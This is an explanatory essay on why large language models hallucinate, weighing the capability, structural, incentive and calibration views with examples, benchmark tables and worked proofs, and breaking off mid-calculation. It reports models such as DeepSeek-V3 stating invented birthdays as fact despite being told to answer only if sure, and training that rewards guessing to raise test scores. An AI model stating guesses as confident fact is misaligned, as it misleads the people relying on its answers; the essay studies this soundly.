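# Does hallucination in capable AI models show limited intelligence, or does it come from how they are trained?

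## What hallucination is and what the disagreement is about

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that an AI model states as fact. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and generate text after training on very large amounts of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the best openly available models, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to respond with a day and month only if it knew. On three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

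The question is why the model gave a date when it could have said "I don't know," as the prompt had in effect asked, and not why it lacked one computer scientist's birthday. Some researchers take such answers as evidence that language models lack a part of intelligence. Others attribute them to how developers train and test the models. The first view calls for a more capable model, and the second for a change in what training rewards.

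### Which errors count

Hallucination is narrower than error. A model that misspells a greeting has made an error but hasn't stated anything false. A model can also have the facts right and choose a bad plan, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from hallucination. Hedged answers are harder to classify. "Possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" gives the wrong birthday for Kalai, and a strict grader would mark it wrong, but the reader knows to check it.

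*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) excludes such answers by defining a hallucination as an incorrect response with no explicit sign of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought that research should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. A count that combines "I'm not sure" with unhedged false answers is of little use here, because it doesn't show whether a model expresses uncertainty when it lacks the answer.

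A hallucination can contradict either the prompt or facts about the world. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The right answer is 1, which can be checked from the prompt itself. Researchers call a falsehood that contradicts the prompt an intrinsic hallucination. The wrong birthday is an extrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts a fact about the world that the prompt didn't contain.

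The term was originally closer to the first sense. Liu and colleagues recount that researchers in machine translation used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source text, and researchers in summarisation extended it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. It later widened to cover false claims about the world. The old and new standards can conflict. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher could call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies general question answering would call it true. Liu and colleagues therefore want test designers to specify what counts as true in every test, and which source takes priority when two contradict each other.

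The distinction also matters for what causes the errors. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, counted the Ds correctly by spelling the word letter by letter, but no such procedure will produce a stranger's birthday.

### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination", and each replacement they propose implies a theory of what causes the errors. In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, often a symptom of illness. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) objects that language models have no experiences, and attributes their falsehoods to their training data and the probabilistic way they generate text.

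One popular alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) says the term appeals partly because it implies neither sensation nor malice. It does imply that the speaker is filling a gap in memory, so Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that survive every rewording of the question they try, which suggests that the fact is missing from the model or out of reach. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". They compare this to a person who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, despite knowing that it was Noah. Usage is not settled, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* associates confabulation with answers that change from one try to the next,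 as the three birthdays did.

The blogger Scott Alexander prefers the word "guess" to "hallucination". His Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that training rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones, so models learn to always guess, and later training only partly removes the habit. He objects to inferring from the word "hallucination" that the errors are a bizarre, inhuman defect, and from there that the model must be matching patterns blindly. He claims that the model gives its best guess while registering internally that the guess is probably wrong. This is an empirical claim, and calling the errors guesses is not evidence for it. The word "guess" also suggests that the system can tell guessing from knowing, which is one of the points in dispute.

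### Training, abstention and calibration

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting a large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage fluently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers of work by Kalai and colleagues, points out that pretraining provides only examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false.

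Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often use post-training partly to reduce hallucination.

An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says "I don't know". Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely its best answer is to be right. The model's confidence indicates this likelihood if the model is calibrated, which means that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers that a calibrated model holds with 70% confidence are right.

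A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it gave every date in the year a probability of 1/365 of being Kalai's birthday, it would be well calibrated but would almost never name the right date. Calibration does not guarantee abstention either, because the same model could print "15 June" without mentioning the odds. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish confidence, which attaches to one specific answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all possible answers. Researchers estimate confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to words, from a percentage that it states on request, or from how often repeated tries agree, and these measures can give different results.

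### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models take a test of 100 factual questions and each gets 40 right. On the other 60, Model A gives 45 wrong answers and abstains 15 times, while Model B gives 15 wrong answers and abstains 45 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 15 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
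| Hallucination rate | 45/60 = 75% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Net score | 40 − 45 = −5 | 40 − 15 = +25 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and it puts the two level. The other two measures come from a benchmark, or standard test, that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built to tell such models apart. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Their net score, which they call the Omniscience Index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with abstentions counting zero. (Both formulas also allow for partly correct answers, which the invented test leaves out.)

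Other tests use different denominators. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for instance, reports hallucinated answers as a share of all questions, which would give Model A 45% and Model B 15%. Dividing by the questions each model attempted would give 53% and 27%, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows the denominator.

If Model B guessed on the 45 questions it abstained on, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time, it could expect 9 more correct answers and 36 more wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise from 40% to 49%, its hallucination rate would rise from 25% to 100%, and its net score would fall from +25 to −2. Any guess with some chance of being right raises expected accuracy. A guess with probability *p* of being right changes the expected net score by *p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds one half. However, a model that abstained on every question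 would have a net score of 0 and beat Model A, though it would be useless.

Some of Model A's 40 correct answers may be lucky guesses, so equal accuracy does not guarantee equal knowledge. But ignorance alone cannot explain why Model A gave more wrong answers, because Model B also lacked the answers to 60 questions and mostly abstained. Real pairs of models show the same pattern, including two OpenAI models whose results the company published.

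### Four explanations

According to the capability view, hallucination shows limited intelligence because the model lacks an ability that a more intelligent system would have, usually the ability to recognise what it does not know. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the strongest version of this claim, that language models "lack metacognition entirely". Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

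On the structural view, hallucination comes from the statistics of pretraining. Text contains many arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays, that can't be inferred from patterns in other data. A model that learns to imitate text will produce plausible errors about these facts even if its training data contain no errors.

On the incentive view, tests and rewards encourage guessing. Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess.

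On the calibration view, hallucination is a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Hu and colleagues group it with other such mismatches, including needless refusals and repetitive, stereotyped output.

These views are largely compatible. Kalai and colleagues hold both the structural and the incentive view, arguing that falsehoods originate in pretraining and survive post-training because of how models are scored. The calibration view hardly competes with either, because Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal" and list right-or-wrong scoring among the root causes of overconfidence.

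Kalai and colleagues appear to disagree with Hu and colleagues about calibration, mostly because the two groups mean different kinds of confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models tend to assign well-calibrated probabilities to pieces of text, and that errors follow from this. Hu and colleagues treat hallucination as miscalibration, but they mean the confidence that an answer conveys to its reader. A model can give "15 June" a suitably low probability and still state it as plain fact.

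The capability view partly overlaps with its rivals. Kalai and colleagues count poor models among the sources of error, citing the miscounted Ds as their example. *Epistemological Fault Lines* calls hallucination a structural consequence of predicting the next word.

The main disagreement is over whether a model has any usable sign that its answer is unreliable. The incentive view depends on such a sign existing, because better rewards would work by making models act on it. If models lack metacognition entirely, rewarding abstention could make them abstain more often but could not teach them to abstain on the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

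The views also differ on how greater capability will affect hallucination. If hallucination comes from limited intelligence, it should decrease as models become more intelligent. OpenAI argues that avoiding hallucination does not require the intelligence of a large model. It gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the small model must still assess its own knowledge, even if recognizing that it knows no Māori is easy.

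### Three meanings of "intelligence"

People disagree partly because "intelligence" in this debate can mean knowledge (how many facts a model can supply), reasoning (what it can work out from them) or awareness of its own limits. The birthday answers show a lack of knowledge, but hardly anyone knows the date. They are not evidence about reasoning, because the date can't be worked out from other facts. If they show limited intelligence, it is in the sense of awareness.

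Researchers who try to define intelligence often include that awareness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from the psychology of human testing. Two of them are general knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning. Avoiding hallucination is part of a third, retrieving long-term memories. By this definition, a model that hallucinates falls short of general intelligence however well it reasons. Scores can also vary widely between abilities, as with GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, which got 9 points out of 10 for knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 4 for retrieval. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, likewise calls metacognition a foundational component of intelligence, but finds no agreement on how far language models have it.

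Awareness of one's limits, however, involves both having some signal that an answer is unreliable and acting on it. Someone who bluffs about a birthday may know that he is bluffing. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates fit equally well with a model that has no such signal and with one whose training taught it to answer regardless. Because the dates differed, a person can detect the model's ignorance by repeating the question, but this does not show whether the model can detect it while giving a single answer.

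## The view that hallucination shows limited intelligence

People who hold the capability view argue from how language models work and from errors that missing facts do not explain. They rely little on cases like DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays, because these do not show whether the model could detect its own ignorance. The strong version of their view is that a language model does not understand what its sentences are about. A milder version is that it does understand them but has a poor grasp of its own limits.

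### Text without meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance, comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data "without any reference to meaning".

Bender first made the argument behind the phrase with Alexander Koller in 2020, and she still presents it (Bender, 2026). A language pairs forms, such as spellings, with meanings. The model is trained to predict strings of text, so it receives only the forms, whereas a child learns words among people who are using them for a purpose. Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict replies well enough to pose as one of them. Then the other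 islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can offer only words that have tended to follow similar words.

If a chatbot works this way, its hallucinations need no special explanation, because it relies only on text whether its answer is right or wrong. It gets Einstein's birthday right because that date occurs often in its training text, and it gets Kalai's wrong because that date is rare or absent there.

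The octopus example doesn't fit the capability view well, though, because Bender and Koller stipulate that the octopus is intelligent. It fails because it has had no contact with bears. Their argument is about what a system can learn from text, which puts it closer to the structural view. Kalai and colleagues also deny that predicting one word at a time causes hallucination. They point out that human speakers produce one word at a time too, and their analysis of errors applies to any system that learns to match a body of text, however it generates its output.

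### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, concluded in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They use the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar does care, because he wants to hide the truth. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker also means to mislead people about his aims, and "soft" if he does not.

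They argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to say true things. If it has intentions, they reflect its design, and its makers designed it to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. True sentences often read that way, so ChatGPT can get facts right more often than chance while being indifferent to the truth. The philosophers accept that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but a rock does not produce sentences that look like claims. Because their charge covers right answers as much as wrong ones, they reject the word "hallucination", which suggests that a process normally in touch with the world has gone wrong. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, they add that attributing agency to chatbots can shift blame away from the people who build and use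 them.

Other philosophers have objected to the charge of "bullshitting". Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the charge has implausible implications, and uses theories of what artefacts are for to give another account of how language models function. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshitting" along with "hallucinating" and "confabulating", because all three apply language about the human mind to a system that detects probabilistic patterns.

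Even if the charge of indifference to truth is fair, it does not show a lack of intelligence. A gifted advertising copywriter can be very intelligent and still not care whether the copy is true. The Glasgow philosophers also liken ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, and suggest that this process gives the system its goals. By the same reasoning, selecting for true answers and admissions of ignorance would give it different goals, which is close to what the incentive view recommends.

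### No model of the world

In June 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models hallucinate because they lack a world model, by which he means a lasting internal record of some part of the world that a system updates as things change. An ant keeps such a record of its position as it wanders, so it can walk straight home, and a chess program keeps one of the board. Marcus wrote that language models have no internal database of facts and reconstruct their answers from scattered bits of text, "and that is why they hallucinate, frequently".

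In one of Marcus's examples, ChatGPT said that his friend, the comic actor Harry Shearer, was British. Shearer was born in Los Angeles, and thousands of web pages discuss where he grew up. This is better evidence for the capability view than the example of Kalai's birthday, because ChatGPT could have learned the correct answer.

Marcus takes another example from chess. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said no and explained the rule. But in a game a reader sent him, ChatGPT jumped a queen over a knight. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to play an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. These models date from mid-2025, so the games do not show what later models can do.

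Marcus has not changed his mind. Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) reports that he considers world models key to artificial general intelligence. It also names Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, among the people working on them. Both men think AI needs world models, but they may mean different things by the term, since Marcus writes that he is not clear how LeCun defines it. Marcus allows one exception to his claim. In 2023 researchers reported that a model trained on the board game Othello had formed an internal picture of the board and used it, and he calls this the only solid result of its kind he has seen.

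Marcus's remedy shows a weakness in the argument. The *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. He says a proper system would hold a record of who wrote what, which developers could easily get from the Library of Congress. This would probably stop the invented titles. But a library catalogue is such a record, and nobody considers a catalogue intelligent. It doesn't produce invented books because it stores titles reliably and returns nothing when a search fails.

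### Self-knowledge as a skill

The milder version of the capability view does not depend on these claims about understanding. A model may understand chess, physics and English and still be a poor judge of its own answers, and judging them takes skill. Most people would think less of a doctor, however much medicine she knew, if she could not tell a diagnosis she was sure of from one that called for another test. If a language model states its guesses in the same tone as its well-founded answers because it cannot tell the two apart, it lacks something that belongs to intelligence, as the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues implies.

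The argument depends on the model being unable to tell what it knows from what it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that students bluff on exams when a blank earns nothing, and that they tend to give specific answers, such as "September 30", when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. Students do this because of how the exam is marked, not because they don't know they are guessing. The same may be true of language models, since several experiments have found signals inside them that help to predict whether an answer is right.

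### Errors that do come from a weak model

Some hallucinations come from a lack of ability, and letter counting is a clear case. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Meta's assistant and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. A web search would not have helped, because the word was in the prompt.

Models miscount letters partly because of how they receive text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. "DEEPSEEK" becomes four tokens, D/EEP/SEE/K. The number for EEP doesn't show that the token contains two Es and a P, so a model that answers at once must already have learned how each token is spelled and must combine those facts correctly. DeepSeek-R1 avoids this problem by spelling the word out before counting its letters.

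Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming that the two had similar training data. But the prompt asked for the number "with no commentary", so V3 had to answer immediately, while R1 could work through the problem first. Some of the gap may come from this difference. Weak counting also does not explain why V3 gave a number at all, when the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

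A model can also be too weak to get a question right whatever its training. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give such a model two sentences to finish:

- She lost it and was completely out of…
- He lost it and was completely out of…

The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must treat them identically. If it produces "her mind" with probability *p*, it can produce "his mind" with probability at most 1 − *p*. It is then wrong on the first sentence with probability 1 − *p* and on the second with probability at least *p*. If the two sentences are equally common, its error rate is at least

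(1 − *p* + *p*)/2 = 1/2.

No value of *p* does better, and more training data would not help.

The example is a special case of a theorem about questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × opt

Here *C* is the number of possible answers, and "opt" is the share of answers that the best model of a given type would still misjudge if it accepted every answer whose probability exceeded some cut-off and rejected the rest. For the two sentences, *C* is 2. A trigram model can do no better than a coin toss on them, so opt is 1/2 and the bound is again 1/2.

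A model whose context reached back to "She" or "He" could get both sentences right, so greater capability would fix this error. But the theorem does not allow abstention, and a trigram model that could say "I don't know" to both sentences would make no errors on them. The example shows why a weak model lacks the right answer, but it does not explain why the model would give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

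### Known facts, wrong answers

Modern models use far more context than two words, but they can still fail to use the detail that decides a question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. Text about short distances usually involves walking, and this association overrides the fact that the car has to be there.

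The researchers describe such errors as a contest between the association that the question calls for and a more common "shortcut". Their main theorem says, roughly, that

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (frequency of the shortcut / frequency of the right association) × (confidence of the shortcut / confidence of the right association)

Frequency means how often each association occurs in the training text, and confidence means how strongly each one leads to its answer. If the shortcut is common enough, it determines the answer. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A looser version allows the prompt a limited influence, and a large enough difference in frequency still determines the answer.

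For their main experiment, they paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people and added a fact that ruled one out. In their example, the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that follows the familiar link from relativity to Einstein wrongly picks Einstein.

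The team put 2,925 such questions to four families of models without web access. They asked each question once with only the two names, and once with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. They also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether the model had the information it needed.

| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
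|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

Ignorance does not explain most of these errors. With little thinking, Claude knew both facts for 76% of the questions and still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those. In every setting, the model got both factual questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. More thinking cut the error rate by over 70% for Claude and DeepSeek, helped GPT slightly and did not help Gemini. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others' because it helped write the questions.

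When the profiles were supplied, the models used the facts in them to get near-perfect scores, whether or not they cared about truth. The Glasgow philosophers, by contrast, expected little from connecting chatbots to a database, because they thought a chatbot would use the contents only to sound more convincing.

Hu, Tong and colleagues found that the shortcut was not simply a preference for famous names. Every model made fewer errors on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one than on the rest. They suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, institution or field, but they could not check this against the training data, which the companies keep private.

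They also wrote 500 everyday dilemmas like the car wash. One asks whether to reach a lighting operator during a live show by headset message or with a tap on the shoulder. DeepSeek chose wrongly on 36.4% of these, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. But most of these errors are bad plans rather than false statements of fact, so they fall outside the definition of hallucination used here.

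This study is the best recent evidence for the capability view, because it shows models failing to use facts that they can supply when asked directly. It is weaker evidence on hallucinations like those about birthdays. Every question offered two options, with no instruction to abstain when unsure, and Hu, Tong and colleagues say that invented facts and failures to abstain lie outside the study's scope. The cause they propose, the frequency of associations in the training text, fits the structural view equally well. In a result that bears on self-knowledge, standard measures of uncertainty in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 0.53 to 0.58 at picking out the wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

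### Clever people who bluff and confabulate

Highly intelligent people also confidently state falsehoods. Marcus thinks many people misunderstand how human errors relate to those of language models. He notes that people say untrue things for many reasons, such as lying or misremembering.

A person's confident falsehoods need not indicate a general lack of intelligence. A student who bluffs knows that he is guessing and does it because a guess might earn him marks, so the bluff is not evidence about his intelligence. A patient who confabulates after damage to his memory believes the false account he gives. His confabulation is evidence that something is wrong, but the fault can be narrow, and he may keep his vocabulary and much of his reasoning.

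Most people who are asked for a stranger's birthday say they don't know it, whereas a language model may make one up. Kalai and colleagues attribute this difference to experience. People learn outside school that making up birthdays is embarrassing, but language models are always treated as if they were taking an exam. A defender of the capability view might reply that learning from embarrassment is part of being intelligent. But a language model can learn only from the feedback its developers give it, so it cannot learn this lesson if that feedback never penalises made-up birthdays.

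### Models that hallucinate and prove theorems

In 2026 AI models proved major theorems that had been open for decades, while models from the same companies went on hallucinating. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucination reveals a general lack of intelligence, and especially with Marcus's claim that "everything that they do is through mimicry", since there was no existing proof to mimic. It is less of a problem for Bender's view, because a computer can check a formal proof by its form alone. A system that handled only form could therefore in principle excel at mathematics while knowing nothing about the physical world.

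Defenders can also point to the help such systems get. Communications of the ACM's *Language models wrestle with gaps in understanding* describes one arrangement, in which a model proposes a proof that is checked by a program written for the proof language Lean. The model tries again until a proof passes. The checker catches the errors, so the model does not have to notice them itself. Ordinary conversation has no equivalent, and the article calls the design a poor fit for chatbots.

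But a proof checker can only accept or reject a proof. The model still has to find it, and blind guessing would essentially never produce a long one. The proved theorems are therefore strong evidence of reasoning ability, but almost no evidence of whether a model can detect when it is guessing.

### What would count against the view

People who hold the capability view can reply that they never expected a model to be equally good at everything. Marcus's chess example illustrates this unevenness, with a model that can recite a rule and then break it in play. If intelligence is made up of many abilities, a model can be brilliant at proofs but poor at judging its own answers, and its hallucinations are a sign of that weakness.

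This is a reasonable reply, but it could make the view impossible to refute. If a hallucination always shows that some ability is missing, whatever other abilities the model has shown, no result can count against the view. Its defenders need to say which ability is missing and how a model with that ability would behave. This is fairly easy if the missing ability is a world model. A model that had one should get through a long, unfamiliar game without an illegal move, and should give Harry Shearer the same nationality however the question is worded. If a model did both and still made up birthdays, the lack of a world model could not be the whole explanation.

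The natural test of self-knowledge is to change the penalty for errors without changing the model. Model A, from the invented test in the previous section, answered 85 of 100 questions and got 40 right and 45 wrong. Suppose that new instructions add a penalty for wrong answers, and Model A now abstains on 30 of those 85. If it cannot tell its guesses from its knowledge, it will drop right and wrong answers roughly in proportion, about 14 right and 16 wrong. If it instead drops 3 right and 27 wrong, it already had a usable signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, and a lack of self-knowledge does not explain those 27 hallucinations.

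Marcus would expect instructions to fail. "You put in stuff like, 'don't hallucinate,' and they hallucinate anyway," he said in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). But the incentive view predicts the same failure, because such an instruction doesn't penalize errors and competes with any habits that training has rewarded. Retraining the model with penalties for errors would be a stronger intervention but a less clear test, because it might teach the model a skill it lacked.

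## The view that pretraining produces hallucination

On the structural view, a model can make things up because it is good at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria. People write sentences like this all the time, so a model that predicts text well must treat them as likely. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But people who use the finished model want true statements, and if it writes a whole sentence like this by itself, filling in a name, a dish and a restaurant, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

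What Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch is an arbitrary fact, because a model can't work it out from anything else in the training text. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from a rule that a model can learn without seeing that pair of numbers. Kalai and Vempala studied arbitrary facts in a deliberately easy setting, where the training text contains no falsehoods, the world does not change, each document states at most one fact, and there are no misleading prompts. They proved that a well-calibrated model still hallucinates in this setting when the training text leaves out enough facts.

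### What the training text leaves out

How often a pretrained model hallucinates depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Suppose the text contains ten birthday statements: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie and one each about two strangers. Two of the ten statements give a fact that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. This rate is also an estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new, by a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

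The reason is that any one of the ten examples can be treated as the next to arrive after the other nine. It counts as new if none of those nine repeats it, which is true only of the two singletons. Ten examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but the margin of error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of examples *n* grows.

A calibrated model has to leave room for these missing facts. Calibration here means that the probabilities a model gives to statements match, on average, how often such statements occur in real text. If 20% of birthday statements in real text concern people the model has never encountered, about 20% of those it generates should be new as well. It cannot tell which new statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. In its simplest form, the result is that with at least 99% probability

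hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The hallucination rate in this formula is the share of all generated statements that are false, which differs from the AA-Omniscience measure. The last two terms are tiny when the training text is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be false.

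More training data would not necessarily reduce hallucination. In many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can reduce a repeated fact to a single mention.

### The "Is it valid?" problem

The 2024 proof did not cover prompts or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 and derived the earlier result from a more general one. Nature published a version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract describes a "statistical pressure towards hallucination" that comes from next-word pretraining.

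The general result compares generating answers with judging whether answers are valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible responses into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. For example, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" belongs in *V*, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" belongs in *E*. In what they call the Is-It-Valid problem, the task is to label each example as valid or not. Half the examples are valid responses, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

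Any base model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every response. Label a response "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

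The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and δ measures miscalibration. A model that would often misjudge whether responses are correct must therefore also generate errors often, unless δ is large.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The rule accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share. Wrongly accepted errors therefore add at least twice their share of the test to the model's error rate.

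Now suppose the rule rejects valid responses that make up a share *q* of the training text. These responses make up *q*/2 of the test. The total probability the model puts below the threshold must be within δ of the training text's, so it is at least *q* − δ. There are at most |*V*| valid responses below the threshold, each with probability at most 1/|*E*|, so at least *q* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*| goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

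As an example, take one person whose birthday is absent from the training text, and leave abstention aside. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It marks the wrong dates correctly and the right one incorrectly. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is

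2 × 1/2 − 1/364 = 363/364 ≈ 99.7%

The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

### Why δ is usually small

δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Anyone with the model and samples of its training text can estimate it.

The bound needs δ because some models never make errors. Suppose a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know", while the training text always gives a date. All of the model's output is above the threshold and none of the training text is, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model to make no errors about arbitrary facts, but only if it matches its training text poorly.

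Pretraining works against such a mismatch. Its usual objective is to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(p) over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text. The model that always abstains gives zero probability to dates that occur in the text, so its cross-entropy is infinite.

Smaller mismatches also raise the loss. Suppose 70% of the training text lies above the threshold, but the model puts only 60% of its probability there. Multiply those probabilities by a number *s* slightly greater than 1, then scale everything so that the total is still 1. At *s* = 1, the cross-entropy changes at a rate of

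0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10

for each unit of *s*. The loss falls, and the size of the slope, 0.10, is exactly δ. Whenever δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions. Training that keeps searching for a lower loss should find it, as long as the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

This argument gives a reason to expect a small δ but does not measure δ in any real model. Kalai and colleagues also point to GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala cite the same results but caution that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration.

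### A worked example

For arbitrary facts, it is possible to calculate the misclassification rate without knowing anything about the model. Take again a person whose birthday is not in the training text, and suppose the rule accepts *k* of the 365 dates. Training gave the model no information about which date is right, so the rule wrongly rejects the right one with probability 1 − *k*/365. On average it also wrongly accepts a share *k*/365 of the wrong dates. Each kind of example makes up half the test, so the expected misclassification rate is

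½ × (1 − *k*/365) + ½ × (*k*/365) = 1/2

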